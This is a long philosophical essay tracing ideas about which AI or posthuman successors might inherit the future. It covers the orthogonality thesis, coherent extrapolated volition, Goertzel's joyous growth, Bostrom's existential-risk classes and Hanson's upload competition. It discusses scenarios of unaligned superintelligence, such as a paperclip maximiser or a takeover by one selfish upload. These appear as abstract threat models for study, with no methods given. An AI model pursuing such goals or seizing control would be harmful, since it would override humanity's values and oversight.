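Bostrom named the general claim the orthogonality thesis in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence and goals are "orthogonal" in the sense that, like positions on two axes at right angles, one does not fix the other. The word "almost" allows for exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind could not have a goal that it was unable to represent.

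Some moral realists, who think that moral truths hold whatever anybody believes about them, reject the thesis. They argue that understanding a moral truth, unlike understanding a fact about rocks, gives a person some motivation to act on it. If a man agrees that cruelty is wrong but feels no reluctance to be cruel, they say, he has learned to use the word "wrong" without grasping what it means. On this view, a superintelligence that understood everything would understand that cruelty is wrong, and would therefore have some motive to avoid it.

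Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and he meant this definition to survive this objection. Even if moral understanding motivates whoever has it, a machine could plan brilliantly without that understanding. The realist may then refuse to call the machine fully rational, but it could still kill people. The objection would make superintelligence safe only if nothing could plan well enough to take over the world without also grasping morality. Human conquerors don't seem to have faced such a limit, although none of them was a superintelligence.

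The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how often an intelligent machine would have bad goals. Engineers who know how to give a machine good goals could accept the thesis without worry.

### What would humanity want if it knew more?

If intelligence does not produce goodness by itself, someone has to tell the machine where to find it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that it should look to human beings. He also admitted that at sixteen he had made "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder", which led him to think that he only had to create a powerful self-improving process and "wave it cheerily on its way".

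Yudkowsky now pointed out that every statement about what we ought to care about comes from a human brain. He did not think this made morality less important, but it meant that a machine with no connection to human brains had no reason to reach the same conclusions. This change in his ethics removes the first step of the argument for deference, that there might be a good independent of human concerns which might require our extinction. The second step becomes the claim that a superintelligence built to work out what we would want would be better at it than we are.

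Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what a person would decide under better conditions. He named four of these conditions and illustrated two of them with an imaginary man called Fred.

1. *If we knew more.* Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so anyone who hands him box A has done what he said without giving him what he wanted.
2. *If we thought faster.* Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would prefer a simpler plan with three ropes and a teddy bear.
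3. *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve harms others. In fact Fred hates him, and Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his earlier decision, so his volition does not include the murder.
4. *If we had grown up farther together.* People form their values by talking and living with others. The machine should therefore predict how they would develop in company, and not what each would become alone in a padded cell.

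The machine would do this for everyone now alive and look for agreement. It would consider how strong and settled people's preferences were rather than just count votes, so a strong, settled preference among 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 per cent. Yudkowsky used "muddle" for wishes that contradict themselves and "spread" for cases where a person might develop in several different ways. Both would weaken a wish's influence, and where the spread was large, the machine should leave humanity's options open.

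Yudkowsky used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to them as they are today. At a short distance, Fred agrees as soon as somebody tells him about the diamond. At a medium distance, he would need years of education first. At a long distance, he would find his own volition incomprehensible. Yudkowsky gave distant selves more power to forbid than to command. If our remote future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow, that would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake today, but a decent reason to stop them destroying it.

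Yudkowsky intended extrapolation as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what humanity wanted to replace it with, rather than as a permanent government. People might turn out to want a constitution, a different kind of AI, or no AI at all. If their wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt was supposed to fail visibly and safely. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would review the predicted outcome in advance and could only approve it or switch the machine off.

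Yudkowsky was unusually frank that the idea was unfinished. He called the essay obsolete in its own text because, two days after writing it, he had decided that his rules about influence did not belong in the starting procedure. He also said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He did not, but Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends it only to people extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets.

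### Change without arbitrary goals

A machine that followed this procedure could help people become posthuman, because the procedure asks what they would choose after learning and growing, and doesn't require them to keep their bodies or present opinions. Yudkowsky expected the results to shock us, as the America of 2000 would have shocked Americans of 1800. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was such a good idea if it led there. He was sure that something about the future would horrify us in the same way, "because things will get better".

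But the changes have to start from us. He wrote that the extrapolation must climb "from the foothills of your current self" and cannot be pulled up by a higher standard. This excludes arbitrary goals. Fred comes from an island where nobody has heard of paperclips or the solar system, yet it is already true that he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even after learning what the words mean. Of the four cases, extrapolation could lead to uploaded people or to machines with human values if people would choose them on reflection, and to machines with unrelated goals only if people would knowingly choose those as well.

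The same standard can apply to beings with no human ancestry. Yudkowsky named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as perhaps the three most important human qualities in his January 2009 post *In Praise of Boredom*, and added that if an alien species had evolved just these, "we might even want to be friends". Moravec's robots would have a better claim than such aliens to be our children, but Yudkowsky would have preferred the aliens if the robots lacked the three qualities.

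It is less clear what makes human values the right standard. A commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?* asked whether human morality was better in some deep sense than that of the Kzinti, fictional aliens whose ideal world contains duels to the death and barely conscious females, along with exploration and technology. The reply was that human morality is better "in the sense that it is ours". This explains why humans should work for a human future and not a Kzinti one, but it gives a Kzin no reason to agree.

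Yudkowsky wrote that if there was a moral argument that any open-minded human would have to accept, extrapolated humans would accept it, and the machine would act accordingly. A moral realist who believes that humans can discover the truth therefore has little to lose from the proposal. The only realists who must reject it are those who believe in moral truths that would leave every human unmoved, however much they had learned, which is the kind of truth Yudkowsky had been prepared to die for at nineteen.

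Learning more could also undermine our values instead of refining them. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad consider arguments that evolution shaped our moral beliefs in ways that give us reason to distrust them. These arguments support drastic revisions to human values, and Dale and Saad hold that no approach to alignment is complete unless it can deal with them. Extrapolated humans would know all about their evolution, and Yudkowsky had once dismissed the wish to survive on these grounds. On his later view, he could reply that evolved values can't be mistaken about moral truth if there is no moral truth apart from human values. But the procedure includes everyone, even people who would find the debunking arguments convincing.

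The procedure also does not guarantee a kind result. Yudkowsky admitted that if only 20 per cent of people would care about fairness after reflection, the other 80 per cent might vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. He still refused to build rights into the starting procedure. He expected that if he listed ten, he would get at least three wrong, and he thought that programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. He hoped that people's better wishes would reinforce one another, because people who love everyone want compatible things, while hatreds tend to cancel out.

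Yudkowsky also denied that the machine's output would have moral authority. If humanity's extrapolated volition disagreed with him, he would not be obliged to change his opinion. His own standard for the right answer was what he would say if he knew more and had grown up farther with everybody else. He described the plan as an attempt "not to be a jerk", because he thought consulting all of humanity was a fair way to act when one machine would affect everybody, even if the machine gave an answer he considered wrong.

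### Goertzel's alternative

Three months before Yudkowsky's essay, Ben Goertzel published a different answer in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004). He agreed that the choices people were making then might determine what came after humanity. He used "transcension" to mean a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind, whether fast or slow. He wanted abstract principles to guide it because he doubted that human preferences were good enough to do so.

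Goertzel built his principle in stages. A rule to maximise happiness alone might produce what he called a universal orgasm, a single wave of joy with no thought or life left in it. He therefore added growth, which he defined as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe, and called the result the Principle of Joyous Growth. He admitted that it was unfriendly to humans, who are far from maximally happy and are "basically begging to be transcended". He then added choice, so that sentient beings could refuse happiness or growth, and named the combination Voluntary Joyous Growth.

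Goertzel wanted choice to count alongside happiness and growth, without overriding them. When two beings wanted incompatible things, he would side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth in the universe. He rejected a version that put choice first, partly because everybody might then retire into private video games forever. But his preferred version offers humans weak protection. If a superintelligence wanted the Earth's atoms and could do more joyful and complicated things with them than we can, its choice would prevail over ours.

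Goertzel thought some principles had a special standing because they were "universal attractors", patterns that tend to arise in many different complex systems. He suggested that moderate compassion was one of them, since people in small tribes live longer when they look after each other. This is the closest his essay comes to the objective morality that Yudkowsky was giving up, although Goertzel accepted that the final choice of principles was not rational. But a pattern can be common without being good, and hostility to other tribes may be an attractor too. Compassion that arises because others are useful also ends when they stop being useful.

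Goertzel criticized Yudkowsky more strongly. Yudkowsky had distinguished the human, which is what we are, from the humane, which is what we wish we were. Goertzel replied that different ways of adding up people's wishes might give different results, and that most people wished for the wrong things. Most of humanity considers belief in God a good part of human nature, he wrote, whereas he felt a duty to keep it out of any AI. One could ask instead what people would wish if they were wiser, but then someone would have to define "wiser" by a standard beyond what humans are or wish to be.

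Yudkowsky answered this last point in his essay that May, although he was replying to someone else. A machine can't work out what people would think if they were wiser until it knows what "wiser" means. It can first work out how they would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then repeat the process for the people who hold that definition. This isn't circular, because each round starts from the one before, but different starting procedures may end in different places. Yudkowsky accepted this, so Goertzel's first objection stands.

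Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed most about who should be able to correct a mistake. Yudkowsky complained that everyone he met had Four Great Moral Principles to program into AIs, and that nobody asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so a machine given perfect copies of ten would still ignore the rest. Goertzel thought that any other value worth having would follow from the three components of his principle, because the machine would provide anything that people would choose and that would make them happier and help them grow faster. He also wanted much more research with early AI systems before anyone relied on such a principle.

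### The mind that never gets bored

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky wrote that any future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. Metamorals are the standards by which people judge and revise their morals, so the inheritance he described included the ability to change those morals.

His main example was boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over again. He imagined a mind that had almost every human value but lacked this one, and so would spend the rest of time replaying "a single highly optimized experience".

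Suppose a mind has a thousand moments to fill and knows two experiences, one worth 100 points and the other worth 99. If repetition doesn't make an experience less valuable, the mind will choose the better one every time and score 100,000. Alternating between the two would score only 99,500, so the second experience never happens. Now suppose instead that the mind gets bored, and each repetition is worth half as much as the one before. Repeating the better experience would bring only 50 points, so the mind switches to the other after one round. Soon both are stale, and it has to find something new.

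Yudkowsky thought most possible minds would not share the human desire for novelty for its own sake. A mind that never tries anything new will miss better options, but he argued that an intelligent mind can explore as a means to an end, without needing boredom. An efficient mind explores for as long as it expects the search to be worthwhile, and then spends most of its time on the best option it has found. He thought that in humans, evolution had turned this useful strategy into an independent desire.

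Yudkowsky gave two further examples. One mind values the feelings that humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels as though it has made great discoveries and helped its friends when it has done neither. The other makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He said he did not know whether the second mind was possible.

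The mind with false feelings is also a problem for Goertzel. His growth principle rules out endless repetition, but an elaborate, ever-changing illusion could satisfy all three of his values if its inhabitants had chosen it. Goertzel might accept that, but anyone who doesn't has to add contact with reality to his list of values.

Yudkowsky said he would welcome a galactic civilisation of beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, and that this is what the future looks like "if things go right". But he argued that people who want to give up control of the future and trust alien minds are relying on human values without noticing. When they picture those minds, they imagine strange civilisations full of curiosity and delight, not a universe of paperclips.

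### Are nearly all unaligned futures worthless?

The three examples show that leaving out one value can ruin a future that has all the others. Yudkowsky said that several different omissions would do this, not that every omission would. To conclude that nearly all futures under unaligned AI are worthless, he also needed some idea of what goals real machines are likely to have, which the examples don't provide. The examples remove a value completely, but a machine whose makers had tried to give it human values might only have a weakened sense of boredom. In the numerical example, even mild boredom is enough to make the mind look for variety, since it would still switch after the first round if each repetition reduced the experience's value by only 5 per cent.

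People also disagree about how bad the repetitive future would be. A utilitarian who counts every moment of happiness equally would consider a universe of repeated bliss enormously valuable, perhaps better than anything humans would have built. Most people probably side with Yudkowsky, but "almost nothing of worth" is still a judgement based on one set of human values. His reasoning also isn't specific to machines, so it may apply to differences between people's values.

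The argument works better for goals unrelated to human values, such as maximising paperclips, than for slightly faulty versions of human values. A paperclip maximiser might explore a great deal while it learned to build spaceships, and if it was conscious, some of that exploration might be worth having. But it would explore only to make paperclips, and would stop when it no longer needed to.

Yudkowsky supported his conclusion with a general rule, that valuable things appear "because a goal system that values them takes action to create them". His own account of human origins contradicts this rule. Natural selection did not value love or music, yet it produced creatures that do. He called this the "morally miraculous stupidity" of evolution. The word "stupidity" suggests he would reply that selection worked slowly and clumsily and left many by-products, whereas a superintelligence could find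 the most efficient arrangement of matter for its purpose and would waste nothing on beings with concerns of their own.

The rule therefore depends on how much control the machine has and how thoroughly it uses that control. If one mind directs everything towards a single goal, whatever the goal leaves out will probably disappear. If many machines share power, or if their goals are easy to satisfy and they leave the remaining matter alone, things that none of them values could survive or even evolve again. Yudkowsky expected the first AI to improve itself very quickly and gain overwhelming power, so he had reason to think the worst case was the most likely. Someone who expects a slower transition involving many AIs can accept all three of his examples and still think that some unaligned futures would contain much of value.

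## How could humanity's descendants survive while its values are lost?

Bostrom thought humanity's descendants could lose human values even if nobody built a machine with bad goals. If many posthumans competed for resources, those who devoted no resources to friendship or music might slowly displace those who did. Intelligent life would survive and might fill the galaxy, but Bostrom considered this outcome the same kind of catastrophe as extinction.

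### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, not the human species. If people gradually became posthuman until no humans were left, this would not be a disaster under the definition, provided the posthumans fulfilled their potential. It would be a disaster if intelligent life lasted for billions of years but wasted its potential.

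He divided existential disasters into four classes. The examples in the table are his.

| Class | What happens | Do posthumans exist? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life suddenly goes extinct | No | Self-replicating nanorobots eat the biosphere |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never become posthuman | No | A world government permanently stops technological progress |
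| Shriek | Posthumans exist, but realise only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | Yes | One selfish upload takes over the world |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything we value | Yes | Evolution erodes our core values |

Transhumanists could therefore get the posthuman future they had worked for and still fail. In the upload example, the first person to move into a computer improves their intelligence, uses the gains to improve it further, and prevents anyone else from following. This new ruler would have a human past and the values of at least one human, but the world would reflect only that person's preferences.

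Bostrom admitted that nobody can identify a shriek without knowing what is desirable. His 2002 definition of existential risk mentions only "potential", which a civilisation of torturers might also fulfil. He changed this to "potential for desirable future development" in a later paper, *Existential Risk*, adding to the definition the standard he had already used for shrieks and whimpers.

The "no" for bangs needs a qualification. Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence both among the bangs, where his example was a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator, and among the shrieks. Which class is right depends on whether the machine is itself posthuman. In one note he described posthumanity as a society of enhanced beings that "we might one day be able to become", which seems to exclude a giant calculator. In another he considered a superintelligence that held humanity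 back for ever, and thought this would be a shriek unless the machine was too limited to be "some form of posthumanity". More capable machines with unrelated goals, as in case C, may therefore be either a bang or a shriek, both of which are disasters.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's definition for setting the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", because it leaves out planetary disasters that cause mass suffering without killing everyone. This is fair for disasters from which humanity recovers, such as Bostrom's example of a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, which he called extremely horrible but endurable. However, the definition does include disasters that leave people alive if the damage is permanent, as it is in every crunch.

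Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. His rule of thumb for people who want to help humanity as a whole, which he called maxipok, was to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. By this rule, preventing a whimper does the same kind of good as preventing extinction.

### Could posthuman values already be ours?

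Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* (drafted by 2001, published in 2005) gives a reason to want posthumans to exist. It also explains how their values could be ours even if they differ greatly from us, which might let us judge their future by what we value.

Bostrom began by arguing that humans can reach only a small part of the range of possible lives. Chimpanzees lack the brainpower to understand human philosophy or ambition, and we may be just as unable to understand those of posthumans. Some obstacles are more mundane, such as our short lifespans. If Beethoven and Goethe had stayed healthy until today, Bostrom wrote, they might have turned into rigid old grumps who talked only about their youth, but they might also have reached a maturity that we can barely imagine. He thought this possibility was enough to justify finding out, though it doesn't assure us that we would like what we found.

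Bostrom then borrowed a theory of value from the philosopher David Lewis. On this theory, something is a value for you exactly when you would want to want it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. The phrase "want to want" excludes cravings you wish you didn't have, such as a reluctant smoker's craving for cigarettes. Lewis's theory is called dispositional because it defines your values by how you would respond under certain conditions, even if those conditions never occur.

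Someone deaf from birth may have no interest in music, but if she would want to love music once she could hear and understand it, then music is already a value for her. Bostrom thought some forms of posthuman life might be values for us in the same way, so we could explore them without giving up our present values. He wrote that the right way to favour human beings is to help us realise our ideals better, even where this takes us beyond our present biology.

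The published abstract gives a different impression, with its call for "a new set of values that are beyond human values". But an editor may have written the abstract, since it refers to Bostrom in the third person, and the essay itself mostly supports the milder reading.

Lewis's theory resembles Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. One weakness is that you might need a posthuman brain to become perfectly acquainted with a posthuman life, and the new brain might give you new desires instead of revealing what you had cared about before. If surgeons rewired a woman to love counting blades of grass, she would know the activity intimately and might be glad to love it, but this would hardly show that it had been valuable for her all along. The theory needs a way to distinguish learning about a life from being altered to like it. Bostrom recommended exploring the posthuman realm carefully and incrementally,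 which would at least give people a chance to notice the difference.

Bostrom also refused to treat good successors as a substitute for the people now alive. He imagined someone instantly and painlessly killing everyone alive and replacing them with six billion new people very similar to the old ones. He thought we should strongly resist this because it would mean six billion involuntary deaths. For the same reason, he wanted as many existing people as possible to have the chance to become posthuman. In this respect he preferred case A, the uploaded people, to machines that shared human values but replaced everyone.

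In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom had been less certain how much the survival of people now alive should affect the definition of disaster. If a desirable future has to include most of them, a smooth transition to posthumanity in eighty years would still be a "shriek", since almost all of them would have died by then. He called this a profound problem about value and did not try to resolve it.

### How evolution could remove what we value

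Bostrom outlined his main example of a whimper in an appendix to *Existential Risks*. He left a fuller essay half-written in 2001 and finished it in 2004 as *The Future of Human Evolution*.

His argument starts from the speed of reproduction. Human evolution continues, but slowly, because each generation takes at least about fifteen years. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly if they had the hardware. They could also predict which traits would succeed and adopt them immediately, without first losing to rivals. Posthumans might therefore evolve much faster than any species has so far.

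Nothing guarantees that such evolution will favour what we value. Bostrom used "hobbyists" for beings that spend some of their resources on unproductive activities. Other things being equal, they would be at a disadvantage against beings that put everything into work and reproduction.

Bostrom answered the objection that evolution has already produced creatures who play, joke and fall in love. He argued that play must have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but that it may not help posthumans. He also warned against drawing much comfort from our own history. Only a planet where evolution produced intelligent observers has anyone to consider the question, so we would find ourselves on such a planet even if most evolutionary histories went badly.

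In the 2004 essay, he listed the kinds of activity he had in mind, including humour, love, art, dancing, philosophy, friendship and sport. He called beings that care about such things eudaemonic, from a Greek word for flourishing. He described two ways they might disappear. In one, uploads gradually hand over their mental work to specialised programs that do it better, until no complete, conscious mind is left. The economy might grow more and more sophisticated with nobody left to enjoy it. In the other, the minds remain conscious, but the most successful do nothing except work.

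*Value is Fragile* describes similar minds that lack boredom or conscious experience, but Yudkowsky was mostly concerned with what happens when designers leave a value out. Bostrom's mechanism could remove a value that the designers had included correctly. Competition could preserve intelligence while discarding the goals because, according to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not determine goals. Moravec had described much the same competition among his Exes, but had not called it a disaster.

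### Two populations

Bostrom distinguished two ways hobbyists might lose. Their share of all resources might keep shrinking even as their own holdings grew, or their holdings might shrink until they went extinct. The following figures are only meant to illustrate the difference and come from neither Bostrom nor Hanson.

Two populations start out equally large. The first reinvests everything it can and doubles each period. The second spends part of its income on what it values, and so grows only 1.8-fold. After *n* periods, the second population's share of the total is

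1.8ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 1.8ⁿ).

The second population's share falls from 50 per cent to about 26 per cent after 10 periods, 11 per cent after 20 and 0.5 per cent after 50. By then the population is almost six trillion times its original size, so its members may not feel that they are losing anything.

If resources were unlimited, the first population's growth would take nothing from the hobbyists, and if everyone had been a hobbyist from the beginning, the future would contain only twice as many of them. But the matter and energy that anyone can reach are probably finite. By the time they run out, the first population may own nearly all of them. The lost potential is then whatever the hobbyists would have done with those resources. Bostrom thought even a merely relative defeat could be a whimper if this loss was large enough.

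The result also assumes that the two populations keep growing for long enough. If resources ran out after 10 periods and both sides kept what they had, the second would hold 26 per cent for ever. Another assumption is that the second population's way of life slows it down. If people with friends and hobbies do better work, some or perhaps all of that disadvantage disappears.

For its values to be lost, the second population must also be unable to wait. Otherwise it could live as frugally as its rival until growth ended, then spend its half of the resources on what it cared about. Competition would then select for patience rather than emptiness, although a population that postponed all enjoyment for fifty periods might forget what it had been saving for.

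Values must also pass reliably from each generation to the next. If in every period one member in a hundred of the first population adopted the second's way of life, and nobody moved in the other direction, the second population's share would settle at 10 per cent. Uploads are dangerous in this respect because an exact copy has the same values as the original.

The example is also too optimistic in assuming that both populations always respect each other's property. If the first could take what it wanted, the second might disappear completely. Bostrom thought that hobbyists would face extinction unless property rights were enforced almost perfectly, and that this would be hard to do over cosmic distances.

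### Putting someone in charge

Bostrom's remedy was to control evolution by changing what succeeds. A government might, for example, tax those who spend nothing on valuable activities and support those who spend something on them. In the illustration, it could take 0.1 from the 2 units that each member of the first population turns into growth and give it to the second. As long as the populations were equal in size, both would grow at the same rate, 1.9-fold.

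However, the tax slows the taxed population's growth. If a rival society as large as both populations together refused to join and kept doubling, the society with the tax would have only about 7 per cent of the total after 50 periods. Bostrom concluded that directed evolution might work only if there was a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, which he called a singleton. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and many different groups and individuals could live under it.

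The remedy has risks that Bostrom himself had described. His list of shrieks included a repressive world government that realises only a few of the good things a posthuman world could contain, and his list of crunches included one that stops progress completely. In *Transhumanist Values* he cited eugenics and Soviet totalitarianism as evidence that central plans to create better people go badly, and said it would be wrong to impose one standard of perfection on everyone. A singleton that taxed and subsidised broad ways of life would interfere less than one that designed people, but it would still have to decide which activities deserved support. If it decided wrongly, people would have no rival society from which to learn what they were missing.

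It might also have to form early. Bostrom feared that the evolutionary process could be difficult or impossible to stop once it had begun, so decisions made soon might determine whether the values survive, even if losing them took a very long time.

### The discussion on SL4

When Bostrom told members of Yudkowsky's mailing list SL4 about the finished essay in 2004, they argued about whether competition would favour minds without conscious experience. Jeff Medina saw no advantage in removing it, and pointed out that blind people are no fitter than sighted ones. Michael Wilson replied on 1 October that human subjectivity depends on irrational habits and limited insight into our own thinking, so a mind designed without these flaws would reach its goals more efficiently.

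Both arguments are weak. Blind people lack both the information sight provides and the experience of seeing, so they are not a fair test of how much experience reduces efficiency. Wilson made consciousness inefficient partly by definition, because he treated it as a set of flaws, though he took comfort in how far minds could improve while remaining subjective. Bostrom needed only the possibility that experience is inefficient, which nobody on the list could rule out.

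Sebastian Hagen responded that turning himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he did after uploading. He did not understand why humour, art or friendship should matter to the value of a human life, and he wanted to discover what had objective moral relevance. Like Yudkowsky in 1998, he thought he could ignore the possibility that nothing did.

Wilson asked what else a human life consists of. He also thought Hagen's cheerfulness supported Bostrom's case for a singleton, since minds like the one Hagen wanted to become might eventually fill the universe with selfish replicators. Wilson would have allowed such a change only if everyone it might affect understood and approved of the consequences. Hagen complained that Bostrom's policy would waste problem-solving ability, but this did not worry Wilson. "Being less efficient just means that things take longer,"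 he wrote, and without competitors there would be no hurry.

Peter McCluskey asked whether anyone should be upset if fully informed people chose to become such minds. Wilson answered that a person might lose something important while becoming informed, without being able to recognise the loss beforehand or miss what was gone afterwards. Wilson was writing about Yudkowsky's extrapolation, but his answer also raises a difficulty for Bostrom's use of Lewis, because the woman who loves counting grass would not report a loss either.

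### Hanson's crowded future

Robin Hanson had described a very similar process ten years earlier and was much less troubled by it. In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) supposed that people would learn to copy human brains into computers before they could design human-level AI. Once they could make one upload, they could make as many copies as they had hardware for.

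He explained the economic consequences using the example of a contract lawyer who has been uploaded and does not care whether copies of her exist. An investor offers to lend a copy the price of its computer and artificial body. The copy would already know contract law, so it would start work at once and repay the loan from its wages. The lawyer agrees if she expects that the copy would still find its life worth living. Other lawyers can do the same, so wages fall until they are near the lowest wage that any one capable lawyer's copies will accept. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers may be copies of that one person.

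Ordinary people escape this fate partly because they reproduce slowly. Bostrom (2009) later noted that the world's population was growing by just over 1 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent for the economy over the previous three decades. He added that humans are not in evolutionary equilibrium, because our present instincts about having children do not maximise how many descendants we have. Hanson expected uploads to close the gap between population growth and economic growth, since factories could produce new workers as fast as somebody would pay for them.

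Selection would then change upload values very quickly. The most numerous uploads would be copies of a few capable people who "value life even when life is hard". They would be less afraid of death and might think losing a copy was no worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Few would raise children, because copying trained adults would be a better investment. Hanson expected uploads to give up "frills" that did not pay for themselves, though he thought they would keep leisure that made them more productive and would not become as poor as possible.

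Hanson suggested that if uploads' brains ran about 260 times faster than ours, a matching body might be 7 millimetres tall and glow like Tinkerbell. Billions of uploads could live comfortably in one high-rise building, some of them among tiny trees under an artificial sun. But pirates might steal a copy and torture millions of its duplicates into working as slaves, and somebody might use torture to change uploads' values. Hanson said he did not advocate such experiments and hoped the natural variety of human values would make them unnecessary.

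He found the prospect less bleak than Bostrom's. Total wealth would rise even as wages fell, so people who owned shares could become richer without working. People who uploaded themselves but made no copies could become practically immortal. If too many people lost out, governments could tax uploads to compensate them. Uploads would also approve of their own lives. By choosing to make many copies living in poverty instead of one rich copy, they would show that they preferred this, just as parents today prefer the expense of children to a life of leisure.

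Hanson also thought competition had shaped familiar human values, so uploads would not be the first to have values formed this way. On the Darwinian view he described, our love of comfort, adventure and friendship served to maximise population in our ancestors' environment. In 2000 he told the extropians list that he especially liked a passage in which Moravec wrote that long-run survival requires "change in directions not of your own choosing".

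The economic argument depends on who owns what. Someone whose only asset is their labour would become poorer, and Hanson admitted that political systems often fail to arrange deals that would benefit everyone. He advised people to diversify their assets while they still could. He wrote that those who did not want to become highly copied uploads should get used to leaving a "rich but marginalized lineage". The second population in the illustration has a similar fate, since it grows enormously but ends up with a tiny share of the total.

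The uploads' approval of their own lives is weaker evidence than Hanson made it seem, because selection in his scenario removes those who would not accept such a life. The survivors would approve of it whether or not it was good by anyone else's standard. Still, his uploads would start as human beings, remain broadly human in design and hold values that some humans already have. A future full of hard-working, uncomplaining uploads may be narrow, but it is much better than one in which nobody is conscious.

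Hanson's forecast also ends before Bostrom's worst cases begin. He limited it to the period when people could copy minds but not substantially redesign them, and said it was particularly hard to see beyond that. Bostrom's uploads become collections of unconscious programs only after this period, when people can take minds apart and keep the useful pieces.

### The race to the stars

Hanson (1998) returned to selection in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, which presents a mathematical model of interstellar colonisation. He had announced an earlier version to the extropians list in March. He wanted to bring economic theory to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which he thought had relied too much on astronomers' intuitions about society. Some astronomers had predicted that only peaceful or spiritual civilisations would last long enough to colonise the galaxy.

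In the model, small craft called seeds land at "oases" such as stars, build colonies and launch more seeds. Hanson assumed that colonists differ in their values, or that their values can change, that colonies make their own decisions, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before reaching it. Suppose each generation of seeds travels a distance *x* and the time from one generation to the next is *T*. The colonists at the very front will eventually be those whose strategy gives the greatest value of

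*x* / *T*, provided that *G* ≥ 1,

where *G* is the average number of seeds from one oasis that reach the next. If *G* were below 1, the lineage would die out. If it were above 1, some colonists could give up part of their growth for speed and pull ahead. At the front, therefore, *G* equals 1. A colony might launch a thousand seeds and expect 999 of them to perish on the way.

In Hanson's model, colonists who stop to enjoy an oasis fall behind. Most colonists at the front may start with other ambitions, but eventually only those who travel as fast as they sustainably can will still be there. Bostrom cited Hanson's paper in 2002 as describing a related "whimper", in which colonists burn up the universe's resources to launch more probes. The model also allows large regions behind the front to have vast unused resources and very few inhabitants, which Hanson offered as a possible explanation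 for why our surroundings look empty.

Hanson (2008) did not think this outcome was inevitable. He wrote that our descendants' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. His Overcoming Bias post *Biting Evolution Bullets* dates the start of that era to when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. As long as the region around Earth is growing quickly, later and richer expeditions could overrun any colonists who break the rules. Once that growth slows and enough varied colonists are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from the centre will no longer reach them.

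Hanson accepted that a strong and lasting central government, which is essentially Bostrom's remedy, might prevent what he called a "cosmic wildfire". But such a government might also become totalitarian. He thought the risk might be worth taking but was "far from sure".

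## Which successors do alignment researchers accept, and what did they inherit?

Alignment researchers try to give AI systems the goals that their makers or humanity intend. Since about 2014, several of them have said which kinds of AI they would be glad to see inherit the future. They generally agree with Moravec and Bostrom that a successor need not be biological. They disagree about how closely its values must match ours, whether people have to survive its arrival, and who has the right to choose it.

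### Strange minds are welcome

Anyone who says that AI should share "our values" risks sounding prejudiced, as if only biological beings could live worthwhile lives. Yudkowsky tried to answer this suspicion in *Cosmopolitan value*, a page he last edited in January 2017 for the reference site Arbital. A cosmopolitan, in his sense, accepts in advance that other beings may lead valuable lives even if we find those lives hard to understand. History supports this attitude, because people have often found strangers' customs repugnant, later learned to appreciate them, and called the change moral progress.

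Someone who has learned this lesson may think that AIs should be free to build whatever civilisation they like. Yudkowsky replied that alignment theorists are cosmopolitans too, and grew up on the same science fiction. He would welcome a galaxy of strange, non-organic beings who enjoyed their lives but, as in *Value is Fragile*, not a universe of paperclips. He thought the two sides differed in their predictions rather than their values, because anyone who understood what was happening in the paperclip universe would be as horrified as he was.

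Yudkowsky therefore accepted successors whose values look bizarre to us at first, provided we would come to appreciate those values if we knew more and thought longer. The page doesn't discuss whether people alive today must survive or agree to the change.

He was probably right about critics who had imagined delightful aliens instead of paperclips. But some people might fully understand a bleak future and still approve of it. Sebastian Hagen, who told the SL4 list in 2004 that he might turn himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind, seems to have been one of them. Also, in earlier moral progress, people learned to appreciate strangers by living alongside them, but nobody can visit an AI's future before deciding whether to allow it.

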